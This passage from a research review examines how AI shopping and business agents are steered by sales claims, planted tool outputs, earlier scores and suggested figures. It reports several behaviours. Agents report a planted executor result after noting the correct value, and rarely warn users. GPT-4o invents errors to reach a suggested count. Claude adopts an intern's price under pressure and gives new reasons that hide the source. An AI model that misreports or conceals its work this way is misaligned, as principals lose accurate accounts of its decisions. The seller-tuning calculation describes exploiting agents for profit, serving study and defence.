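Sellers can also gain by rewriting a product's description. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues picked one product per category and gave an AI seller agent the product's features, a screenshot of the page and every product's market share. The seller agent was told not to invent features and suggested a new description. The researchers compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. On average, the product's share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6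 with GPT-4.1.

Three quarters of the rewrites behind those averages made no significant difference, while one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. Each seller had only one attempt, and no competitor responded. A seller who could keep trying could discard the rewrites that failed and keep one that worked.

### What a sales claim is worth in money

Both experiments mainly record how often agents choose the product with a cue. If two claims each lead the agent to choose the product every time at equal prices, that rate can't show which claim is stronger. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) avoid this problem by raising the price of the product with the claim until the agent stops preferring it. The premium at that point is the claim's price-equivalent.

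Their procedure works like this:

1. Take two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add a sentence to one description.
2. Ask the model which product it would recommend, allowing only "Left" or "Right" as an answer. Each product has the sentence in half the trials, and the product with the sentence comes first in half of them.
3. Raise the price of the product with the sentence by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26 per cent.
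4. Ask 24 times at each premium for each of six product pairs.
5. Find the premium at which the model chooses the product with the sentence half the time, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest results.

Suppose two products both start at $100, and the price of the one with the sales claim is then raised. If the agent chooses that product 55 per cent of the time at $112 and 25 per cent of the time at $118, a straight line between those two points crosses 50 per cent at $113, so the claim's price-equivalent is 13 per cent. Testing one claim takes 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials, and the whole audit took 113,472.

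GPT-4o was the main model. For headphones, six conditions won at least 95 per cent of choices at equal prices, yet their price-equivalents ran from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. Converted to a $100 product, some of the results are:

| Sentence on the product | Chosen at equal prices | Price at which the choice is even |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | $101.60 |
| A remark about a printed serial number | about 100% | $102.00 |
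| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | $112.90 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | at least 95% | $121.40 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | $122.30 |

In the last row, the other product's description expressed the same fact with the words "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." A test at equal prices would rank this wording below the scarcity notice, even though it was worth about 14 times as much money.

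These premiums aren't the markups that would earn a seller the most. At $112.90, the seller with 10,000 customers loses half the recommendations it would get at $100. With a smaller increase, it might keep nearly all of them.

A price-equivalent also depends on how much the model cares about price:

price-equivalent = pull of the claim ÷ sensitivity to price

If a claim adds 2 to a product's score and each extra 1 per cent on the price subtracts 0.2, the claim is worth 10 per cent. For a model that subtracts 1 instead of 0.2, the same claim is worth only 2 per cent. To see this difference, Buecheler and colleagues also offered each model two products without any claim, one of them 10 per cent dearer. The first column of figures below gives the share of choices that went to the dearer one, and the others give price-equivalents in per cent:

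| Model | Chose the dearer product | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Expert recommendation | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110 | over 110 | 1.9 | over 110 |

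Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing some products even at more than twice the price. This mostly reflects indifference to price, since it also chose the more expensive of two plain products almost half the time. Claude Sonnet was sensitive to price, preferring expert-recommended products at equal prices but giving them up for a small saving.

The same dependence explains why Allouah and colleagues' premiums are so much larger. On their page of eight different products, a 10 per cent price increase would lower GPT-4.1's chance of choosing a product only from 10 to about 8.7 per cent. When GPT-4o chose between two nearly identical pairs of headphones, the same increase was enough to make it almost never choose the more expensive pair. A sales claim is therefore probably worth more where products are hard to compare.

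Buecheler and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact percentages. Rephrasing the request changed the effect of strong claims by up to about 8 points, and the effect of the claim about 10,000 customers ranged from 10 per cent to more than 26 per cent depending on the product pair. The models also had to answer in one word without thinking first, unlike the agents in ABxLab.

### Rewording a fact and adding one

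Some of these sentences change only how a fact is expressed. Buecheler and colleagues compared "25% of shoppers" with "1 in 4 shoppers", and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 with 9.6 out of 10. For headphones, GPT-4o's price-equivalent was 0.0 for both changes in wording. If the model had simply favored larger numbers, the 9.6 would have had an advantage, so it evidently took the scale into account as well as the figure.

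The same model failed on the sentences about buyers who keep or return the product. Both descriptions give a return rate of 10 per cent, so the 22.3 per cent premium is hard to justify by the evidence. This is the clearest breach of judgment integrity in the audit. Llama-3.3-70B showed no such effect, so not all models have this weakness.

A claim about customers is different because it can be evidence. The first two versions in the series, "A popular choice" and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", were worth 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. The version with 10,000 customers was worth 12.9 per cent, but it was also the first to call the product a best seller, so the larger number may not explain the whole jump. The ratings in the listings may also have contributed. In one headphone pair, both products already had 4,400 ratings, so a claim of over 1,000 customers gave the agent almost no new information,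 while a claim of over 10,000 gave it some.

GPT-4o also took some account of whether the experts' field matched the product. A recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8 per cent on headphones but only 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine, where a recommendation by coffee experts was worth 21.6 per cent.

None of this makes the full premium reasonable. The experiment treats the claims as true, but the agent can't check them, and a seller can easily add another zero. If most sellers of mediocre headphones would make the same claim, the agent learns as little from it as from the minimum price stated by Carson's house sellers.

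### Crossed-out prices and fake deals

A crossed-out price is the most direct way for a shop to use an anchor. Suppose two similar pairs of headphones cost $60 each, and one listing adds that the price used to be $120. The shopper pays $60 either way. The old price might be a sign of better quality, or a sign that nobody bought the headphones at $120. The seller might also have invented it, which is illegal in many places. An agent that treats the $60 difference as money saved is mistaken, because the shopper was never going to pay $120.

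*What Makes a Sale?* (2026) is one of the few studies to remove the old price while keeping the current one. Language models played customers in a simulated shop. One version of a listing showed a 10 per cent discount, an original price of $29.99 and a sale price of $26.99, while another showed only the $26.99. Without the original price and discount notice, about 54 per cent of the buyers' responsiveness to price remained, so nearly half of their apparent sensitivity to price was a response to how the listing presented it.

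These models were imitating human customers, though, and people like discounts. A good imitation should respond to a crossed-out price, even if an agent spending someone else's money should not. Tests of shopping agents have given less consistent results. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tried eight common promotions on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence people. Crossed-out prices and scarcity notices had inconsistent or negative effects.

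An effect that varies between models can still harm shoppers, because a seller who knows which model is buying can show a crossed-out price only to the models that respond to it.

Some discounts are fraudulent. Squire's *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam* describes an invented knitwear boutique that advertised a goodbye sale with 70 per cent off. The fake retailer got past both a news publisher and an AI shopping tool. A shopper who buys from such a retailer may lose the whole payment, not just the difference between a good price and a bad one.

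In the largest test of fake deals, from November 2026, nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37 per cent of them (Manic, 2026, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*). Only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42 per cent of the time on average.

That rate shows that many agents will buy an offer a person would find suspicious, but not how much of the attraction came from the claimed discount. If the same product at the same price would have won 30 per cent of the runs without the claim, the claim added only 7 points, but if it would never have won, the claim accounts for the whole rate. The rate is also for an obviously fake discount. A fake discount of 20 per cent would give an agent less reason for suspicion and might succeed more often.

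A cleaner experiment would keep the product and its current price fixed and vary only the former price: none, a true one with evidence of past sales, and a false one that the agent could check. An agent is judging evidence if it follows the true price and rejects the false one, but not if it responds equally to both, even if the effect is small.

### Decoys

A seller can also steer a choice with a decoy, a product it doesn't expect to sell, even when every price is genuine. For example, a seller might offer a small coffee machine for $80 and a large one for $120. Adding a third machine that is worse than the large one and costs $130 makes $120 look reasonable, and people are often more likely to choose the large machine.

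The experiments with two products can't detect a decoy effect, which requires at least three. Cherep and colleagues also ran a smaller check with 20 sets of three, but they chose the products to confirm their earlier findings rather than to act as decoys.

The analysis of the eight-product page uses a conditional logit, in which an added product takes share from all the others in proportion to their existing shares and can never make another product more popular. The analysis would therefore miss a decoy effect even if the agents' purchases contained one. The direct test would be to show agents the two coffee machines with and without the third and count how often they choose the large one.

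### Prices that the agent has to look up

A low price can mislead an agent that hasn't read other details, such as the package size. For example, a 250-gram bag of coffee at $9.99 costs $4.00 per 100 grams, while a 500-gram bag at $14.99 costs $3.00.

*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. In their simulated shop, Tool-Lab, an agent makes a separate tool call to see each product detail, so the researchers can tell which details it checked before choosing. Eight models bought coffee, with either the specific goal of getting the lowest price per weight or a vaguer goal. Checking a detail was free in some sessions and cost a simulated $10 in others.

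| Goal | Chose the lowest unit price, free looks | Chose it, $10 per look |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and looking at product details carried a penalty, the models often skipped the package weight and the cents. An agent that reads only the dollars sees $9.99 as $9, which makes it look a dollar cheaper than $10.00. Because separate fields for dollars and cents are artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field, and the models still skipped the weight.

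The drop to 29 per cent may reflect sound economics rather than carelessness. Few bags of coffee could save a shopper $10, so an agent that took the fee seriously should have stopped looking. Likewise, the agents with a specific goal may have spent more on information than they saved on coffee. That would be right only if the shopper wanted the lowest unit price at any cost, which would be unusual.

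Reading another page or label takes real assistants time and computing rather than a $10 fee, but they could come to face actual fees. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes markets in which agents buy verified product information piece by piece. An agent would estimate how much each fact is likely to improve its choice, buy the most cost-effective one, and stop when the next fact costs more than it is worth. In such a market, a seller could benefit from showing a low price while the package weight is expensive to find out, even if every number is accurate.

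### When the shopper wants a sensitive agent

A large response to price or ratings isn't a fault in itself. If two products have equal ratings and similar features, most people would want an agent to buy the cheaper one every time. Llama 4 Maverick comes close to doing this, with a price effect of 93.2 points. Price had a much smaller effect on the people in the ABxLab experiment, but that doesn't mean they shopped better.

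Ratings need more judgment because their reliability varies. One $38.99 pair of headphones in ABxLab had a rating of 70 per cent from two reviews, which could be one of four stars and one of three. One more star from either reviewer would have raised the rating to 80 per cent. That 10-point difference is the widest gap that Cherep and colleagues allowed in their original pairs. It deserves far more weight when the ratings come from 5,000 reviews than when they come from two.

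Agents also respond to the shopper's preferences, which were not specified in the main experiments. Cherep and colleagues added them for six models. When the instructions described a user who distrusts experts, expert recommendations had almost no effect. When the user valued expert recommendations highly, they almost always decided the purchase, and price and ratings lost most of their influence. Some of the agents' apparent gullibility may therefore come from having to guess what "the best product" means to an unknown customer.

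The agents followed users' stated preferences too rigidly. When users said they preferred one feature, the agents largely ignored the others, but a user on a tight budget usually still cares whether the headphones work. A seller of poor products can easily exploit an agent that will accept any drop in quality to save a dollar, even though the agent is doing roughly what the user asked.

Some responses are errors for nearly any shopper, such as choosing a camera based on the order of two tabs, or viewing a return rate more favorably because the seller stated it as the share of buyers who kept the product.

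### How far the older results carry over

Most of these measurements come from models that have since had several successors. Even the October 2026 audit by Buecheler and colleagues ran its full set of claims on GPT-4o. Jev, a later model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, responded differently. The claim about 10,000 customers was worth only 2.0 per cent to Jev, but 10.8 per cent when Jev received the same listings in a structured format.

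In ABxLab, GPT-5 was less easily swayed than GPT-4o in some tests. When ratings and prices were equal, GPT-4o favored the product it viewed second by 39.5 points, while GPT-5 had no significant preference for either position. Sales cues moved GPT-5 by 13.4 points on the original pairs, compared with 30.7 for GPT-4o, but by 53.3 points when ratings and prices were equal. GPT-5 seems better at using real differences between products, but it still relied on sales cues without them.

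Allouah and colleagues found that replacing a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release changed the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. The products that gained from the update had the same prices and descriptions as before.

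## What happens when a tool result, an earlier score or a suggested budget supplies the figure?

A shopping agent has less reason to doubt its own calculator, a report from another agent or the score a reviewer gave last week than it has to doubt a seller's listing. If one of these more trusted sources supplies a false figure, the agent may copy it, or may give a different figure that is closer to the false one than it would otherwise have been.

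An agent's average order doesn't show whether it copies a proposed figure or moves partway toward it. Suppose an agent that would order 40 units on its own reads a proposal to order 60. If its average order over many runs is 50, it may have ordered 50 every time, or 60 in half the runs and 40 in the rest. A principal with a record of what the agent read can recognize a copied 60, but won't find a figure in the record that matches an order for 50.

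### False results from tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured copying by changing what three tools returned to 14 models. The models used web search to answer 418 factual questions and ran programs in a code executor to solve 300 arithmetic problems. They also asked a sub-agent, a second language model that works for the first, to summarize documents.

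The plausible corruptions were search results that gave a former or easily confused answer, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor, summaries with one false main claim, and wrong numbers printed by the executor. The adoption rate is how often an agent that received corrupted content repeated it in its final answer. The override rate is the same measure limited to questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

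| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The search answers include names and dates, so only the executor test is purely about numbers. A high adoption rate doesn't prove bad judgment, because people give agents tools to supply information the model lacks. The override rate is better evidence, but even when a model can answer without the tool, using the search result may be reasonable because it could be more recent.

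Even when Yang and colleagues replaced the answer with one from an unrelated question, so that the search results gave "11" as the German chancellor, for example, agents repeated the replacement 12.6 per cent of the time.

Agents adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly (76.6 per cent) than for facts that never change (59.7 per cent). Many prices change quickly, so a buying agent will often have no reliable memory to check a false price against.

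Four stronger models did only somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 49 and 59 per cent and override rates between 33 and 40 per cent. With so few questions, the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, has a 95 per cent interval of 14 to 55 per cent.

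Resisting false results from one tool didn't mean resisting them from another. Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, copied only 4.9 per cent of the executor's wrong numbers but 67.7 per cent of the false search answers.

### How the executor's numbers changed

Yang and colleagues let the agent's code run normally and then altered every number in the output by the same factor. For each problem they drew a percentage p between 1 and 100 and calculated

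r = 1 + p/100

They multiplied the true output by r in half the problems and divided it by r in the other half. They also reversed the sign in half of each group. They sampled p on a logarithmic scale, so about half the values were below 10 and many of the errors were small.

One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. With p at 20, r is 1.2, so the executor prints 8.456 or 5.872, with or without a minus sign. An agent could catch this error without a calculator, because 2.5 to the seventh power is about 610 and to the eighth about 1,526, so the answer must be slightly above 7. Rerunning the code would not help, because the factor stayed the same throughout a problem, and a repeated 8.456 could look like confirmation. Asking the executor for 1 + 1 would expose the fault, because an executor that printed 8.456 would print 2.4.

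Agents copied 56.3 per cent of the wrong results that kept the right sign and only 14.7 per cent of those with the sign reversed. The overall rate of 35.5 per cent therefore understates the risk from a planted figure, because nobody who wanted to mislead a buyer would turn a positive total into a negative one. Agents also copied wrong results more often for logarithms, which are harder to check, than for additions (57.1 per cent against 13.0 per cent).

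Whether the number came from a tool or from the user made an even larger difference. Six models copied 40.2 per cent of the executor's wrong numbers, but only 1.8 per cent when the user's message stated the same numbers. The agents had been instructed to use the executor, which may explain part of the gap. A model that corrects a customer's arithmetic in a chat may therefore still accept the same mistake from a spreadsheet program. Models adopted search results about as often when the user supplied them as when the tool did.

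### Noting the right value and reporting the wrong one

Some agents worked out the correct number but reported the wrong one. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that came just before answers copied from the executor. The correct value appeared in that reasoning in 73.0 per cent of cases for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B and 64.2 per cent for that of the larger Qwen3-235B. In the logarithm problem, an agent doing this would write down 7.047, receive 8.456 from the executor and answer 8.456.

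Mentioning the correct value doesn't mean the model believed it, and the count includes cases in which the model mentioned it only to reject it. A model may also have good reason to trust a computer over its own arithmetic, but if it sees a conflict, it could at least report it. The smaller Qwen model never did so in these cases, and the larger one did in 12 of 173. Across the search and executor tests, only 4.2 per cent of the answers with copied content included a warning to the user.

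The two small GPT models in the comparison mentioned the correct value in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. They may have noticed it more often than that, because OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning. Agents tended to make more tool calls after a corrupted result, especially with the executor, which suggests that some detected a problem.

Errors from two tools can combine. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks in which the agent had to find a fact about literature, look up a number for it in a table and use that number in a calculation. The agents solved 98.4 per cent of the tasks when search and the executor returned correct results, but 19.8 per cent when both returned plausible but corrupted ones. When a sub-agent replaced search, the corresponding figures were 98.8 and 26.2 per cent. An agent that looks up a unit price and then calculates the cost of an order depends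 on two tools in the same way.

### How a wrong figure passes from agent to agent

A tool can also give an accurate answer to the wrong question. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted seven older models' first tool call and changed one detail, such as asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. The starting figure was high partly because the program around the models did not tell them what format the tools required. Where the altered call ran without a technical fault, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points.

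Gurram had three language models judge the same answers against descriptions of the tasks. Without the right data, they missed nearly all of the damage, and their verdicts implied an increase of only 2.5 points.

A wrong figure becomes even harder to recognize when several agents work on it in turn. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents to report on companies' finances:

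1. A researcher extracts figures from official filings.
2. An analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures.
3. A writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
4. A reviewer checks whether the report is consistent with itself.

Each agent receives only the text the previous one wrote. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher agent's output across 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

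One example of the process uses Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the analyst is given $71.2 billion and calculates a rise of 8.3 per cent on the previous year. The writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report. A rise of 8.3 per cent implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure would have meant a fall of about 4 per cent. The final report would be wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size, and it would explain a rise that never happened.

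Without any checks, 60.7 per cent of the false figures were still in the final report. In another version, a program compared figures with reference values each time one agent passed its work to the next, and sent corrections along with the text. The table shows how many false figures remained after each agent had finished:

| | Analyst | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 92.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
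| Check at every handoff | 70.2% | 24.6% | 16.2% |

The first check detected 75.4 per cent of the false figures, and the two later ones brought the total only to 76.9 per cent. In about a third of the cases the program caught, the next agent removed the false figure but did not replace it with the right one. The false figures became less common even without checks, probably in part because the writer left some numbers out.

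Singh and Pawar also tried a single check after the reviewer, which left 58.4 per cent of the false figures in place. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But no agent remained to correct any errors this late check detected, so it could hardly have changed the report. A late check that blocked the report would have done more good.

False figures are harder to catch when reviewers rely on plausibility alone. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0 per cent of the false figures in the researcher's output and 50.9 per cent in the final report. Several models were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts, because a percentage that is off by several points often looks absurd, while a cost that is 15 per cent too high does not.

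These errors entered after the researcher had read an accurate source. A planted figure is usually in the source itself, such as a supplier's quotation, so a program that compares the agents' text with the quotation would approve it. Such a check stops agents from distorting a figure before it reaches the decision, but catching a planted figure requires a second source.

### Earlier scores and model judges

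Firms use language models as judges to score text, filter content and decide whether work needs another revision. An earlier score often remains in the context when the judge reads the next version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the earlier score affects the new score.

Eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality. Each judge saw every text in three versions:

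- with no information about earlier reviews
- with a note that the text was a revision
- with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score

The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from 0 to 3.99, so they carried no information about the text and were always below the pass mark. Comparing the third version with the first gave these results:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed |
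|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, with Llama-3.1-8B as the exception. The evidence for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B barely rules out zero effect. The two increases in the last column could be due to chance.

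A judge might also mark a text down because a third or fourth attempt implies earlier failures, even if it saw no earlier score. Comparing the third version with the second doesn't isolate the score's effect, because the third also adds the attempt number and arranges the information differently. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore describe the result as the total effect of the block of information. The experiment also can't show whether a high score would raise the next one, because every earlier score was a failing one.

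Two small follow-ups with GPT-4.1 gave a cleaner test by changing only the number. For one summary, the attempt number stayed at 2 while the earlier score was set to 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point on the earlier one, an anchoring index of 0.27. The attempt number can't explain this drift. However, the judge wasn't told that the earlier scores were random, and a genuine earlier score would be some evidence of quality.

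The result for a piece of creative writing was different. GPT-4.1 gave it 5.00 on average with no information about earlier reviews and 4.36 when shown an earlier score. But the probability that the new score would begin with a 4 was almost exactly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have reacted more to the presence of a failing score, or to the details around it, than to the score's size.

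An earlier verdict can also lead a judge to repeat a mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had sorted all the messages into three categories, and the system's original model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of these errors when it saw only the message, but 11.3 per cent when it also saw the wrong label and the details of a previous attempt.

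For the other 219 messages, the researchers invented a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without the label, it changed its judgment on 17 to match the wrong label. Labels aren't numbers, but this test checks the model's judgments against human ones, whereas the scores from 0 to 5 had no correct answer.

### Being told how many errors to find

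A suggested total can make an agent find too much or too little. Dekun Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages with three to seven language errors each. One prompt stated that the passage had exactly two more errors than it really had, and another that it had two fewer. The two prompts therefore differed by four errors:

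| Model | Change in reported errors | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The high indices come mostly from copying. The GPT and Claude models repeated the higher number exactly in 93 to 100 per cent of their answers, while the Gemini models never did. Even without a suggestion, the Gemini models reported two to three errors too few, so they weren't necessarily better judges.

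A model sometimes invented errors to reach the suggested number. One passage had four errors, and GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number of errors as six, the model reported the same error and added five false ones, including four spaces that did not exist. A low suggested number reduced the errors Claude Haiku 4.5 reported in another passage from 11 to two.

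The prompt told the models that the number was exact and asked them to find that many errors. Either obedience or anchoring could therefore explain the results, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The number also came from the user, not from an outsider's data. An agent checking invoices might respond differently to a supplier's note that mentions two discrepancies. If it responded the same way, it would stop looking after finding the second.

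Correct numbers didn't help much either. In a follow-up with 83 of the passages, Dekun Yang compared a prompt with no number to one with the true number. Agreement with the true count rose by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the quality of the corrections rose by only 0.04. An auditor who checked only the totals would greatly overestimate the agents' improvement.

### Suggested prices and a second question

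*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* shows drift and copying in the same pricing task. The models had to price a premium T-shirt. Their instructions gave its cost ($12), the target margin and the prices of competing products, including $40 to $95 for other premium basics. Without a suggested price, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97.

In one version, the instructions also said that someone, such as an intern or a consulting firm, had suggested a price. A suggestion of $78 raised Claude's average by $6.41, which is 45 per cent of the gap between its average without a suggestion and $78. Only 14.8 per cent of its answers were exactly $78. If those answers would otherwise have averaged the same as the rest, copying accounts for about a third of the rise, and the remainder comes from other answers moving towards $78.

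Counting only exact matches can understate copying. When $70 was suggested, GPT-5.4 Mini answered exactly $70 only 7.0 per cent of the time, but 85.2 per cent of its answers were within $2 of that figure.

In the other version, the model first recommended a price on its own. The researchers then asked whether it was sure and stated the suggested price and its source. If the model did not adopt that price, they repeated the suggestion up to four times in increasingly firm words. The table shows how often Claude recommended exactly the suggested price:

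| Suggested price | Suggestion came first | After one follow-up | After up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| $30 | 2.9% | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| $52 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| $78 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| $100 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 83.4% |
| $1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the follow-up, Claude began copying the suggested price instead of drifting toward it. When the suggestion was $100 or more, Claude either adopted it exactly or stayed within $2 of its original price, and rarely chose anything in between. After one follow-up suggesting $100, its average would be about $87, a price it hardly ever recommended.

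Claude also changed its reasons. In one case, it first recommended $48 for a T-shirt, which it called a competitive price for a premium basic. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and described the same T-shirt as a luxury product. A manager who saw only the second answer would find a confident argument and no sign that an intern had suggested the price.

GPT-5.4 Mini was harder to influence. It adopted a suggestion of $70 in 32.1 per cent of cases after one follow-up and in 68.1 per cent after up to five. By then, it had adopted $90 in only 10.7 per cent of cases and had never adopted $160. The source of the suggestion also continued to matter. After one follow-up, the model adopted $70 in 67.0 per cent of cases when the suggestion came from McKinsey, but in 15.2 per cent when it came from an intern. Claude adopted $78 in at least 94.8 per cent of cases whatever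 the source.

Because the follow-up contained both a question and a price, the experiment can't separate the effect of being doubted from the effect of the number. Some deference is also reasonable when a manager asks for a particular price, since the decision belongs to the firm, but that doesn't justify moving to $160 at an intern's suggestion when the instructions place the product in a cheaper category.

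### Budgets, stock and shared resources

None of these studies asked an agent to divide a budget, order stock or ration a shared resource after it had seen a proposed allocation. Liang and Xu's study of negotiations over order quantities comes closest, but the opening quantity there often revealed what the buyer knew about demand. For now, the likely effect of a proposed allocation has to be inferred from the results on prices and scores.

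When an agent orders stock, the cost of following a suggested quantity depends heavily on whether the agent moves partway toward it or copies it. Suppose a shop buys a product for $30 and sells it for $60, and unsold units are worthless. Demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10, so the best order is 40 units. A supplier suggests ordering 60 units.

In the pricing experiment, a suggestion of $100 moved Claude 15 per cent of the way from its own average, and a suggestion of $90 moved GPT-5.4 Mini 54 per cent of the way. Both suggestions were nearly 60 per cent above the model's own price, so they are roughly comparable to an order that is 50 per cent too large. If the same pull applied to quantities, the results would be:

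| Response to the proposal | Order | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40 units | $961 |
| Drifts 15 per cent of the way | 43 units | $950 |
| Drifts 54 per cent of the way | about 51 units | $829 |
| Copies it | 60 units | $595 |

A small drift from the best order barely reduces profit, but copying the supplier's proposed quantity loses more than a third of it. If orders follow the same pattern as Claude's prices, a supplier would gain little by putting the proposal in a catalog and much more by repeating it after the agent has named its own quantity.

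A budget has a fixed total, so an inflated proposal for one department takes money from another. The error can also carry over from year to year. Suppose two departments should share a budget equally, but last year's split was 60 to 40 because of a project that has since ended. An agent that copies the previous year's split will repeat the error every year. An agent that moves 45 per cent of the way from an equal split toward the previous year's, as Claude did with the $78 suggestion, will give the first department 54.5 per cent this year, about 52 per cent next year and about 51 per cent the year after.

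Last year's budget usually contains useful information, such as which commitments are still running. A team's request for a share of something scarce, such as computing time, is usually informative too, but an agent that moves its allocation toward every request will reward the team that exaggerates most.

Many allocations also depend on whether a score meets a cut-off, and there drift can do as much harm as copying. If a fund supports projects that score at least 4, a drop of 0.41, the average for GPT-4.1 as a judge, would turn a score of 4.3 into 3.89. The project would lose its whole grant because of an earlier score that may have had nothing to do with its quality.

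## What could numeric steering do to markets, and which laws apply?

A seller who finds a number that raises what one agent pays can show the same number to every later agent. The increase may be too small for any buyer to notice but still be worth a lot to the seller across many sales. The search is also inexpensive because the seller can test numbers on a copy of the buyer's model instead of on real customers.

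### A small shift, many sales

The following calculation shows the scale this could reach. Every input is an assumption chosen for illustration:

- A seller sells 50,000 cameras a year to agents, at $400 on average, and earns $60 on each.
- 60 per cent of those agents run on the same model.
- A particular opening price raises that model's average payment by 1 per cent, or $4, and doesn't affect the other agents.
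- Prices vary between negotiations with a standard deviation of $30.
- A simulated negotiation costs the seller five cents.

The higher opening price then brings in an extra 30,000 × $4 = $120,000 a year. Testing 20 opening prices 1,000 times each costs 20 × 1,000 × $0.05 = $1,000. The higher price might put off some buyers, but the seller still gains unless it loses more than about 6 per cent of its buyers, because each remaining sale earns $64 instead of $60.

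A shift of 1 per cent is modest compared with the camera experiment by Oh and colleagues, in which raising the opening offer by $30 cost Gemini 1.5 Pro's principal almost 3 per cent. Newer models may be less affected, and a real seller would have to guess which model the buyers use.

Buyers have little chance of noticing. With prices this variable, it would take about 900 purchases at each of two opening prices to detect a $4 difference reliably. The seller can simulate that many purchases, but someone who buys one camera can't detect the difference from its price. A careful seller would also retest the best of its 20 opening prices, because even if all 20 worked equally well, the best would look about $1.80 better than average by chance.

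The $120,000 is a transfer from buyers to the seller. Competition might return part of it to buyers if rival sellers used the same trick and then undercut one another. The waste comes from agents buying a worse product and from sellers spending money on tuning numbers instead of on better cameras.

### Errors that do not cancel

When people misjudge a price, some guess too high and others too low, so the average of many buyers can be close to right. This works only if their errors are at least partly independent. If each of N buyers has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

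standard deviation of the average error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

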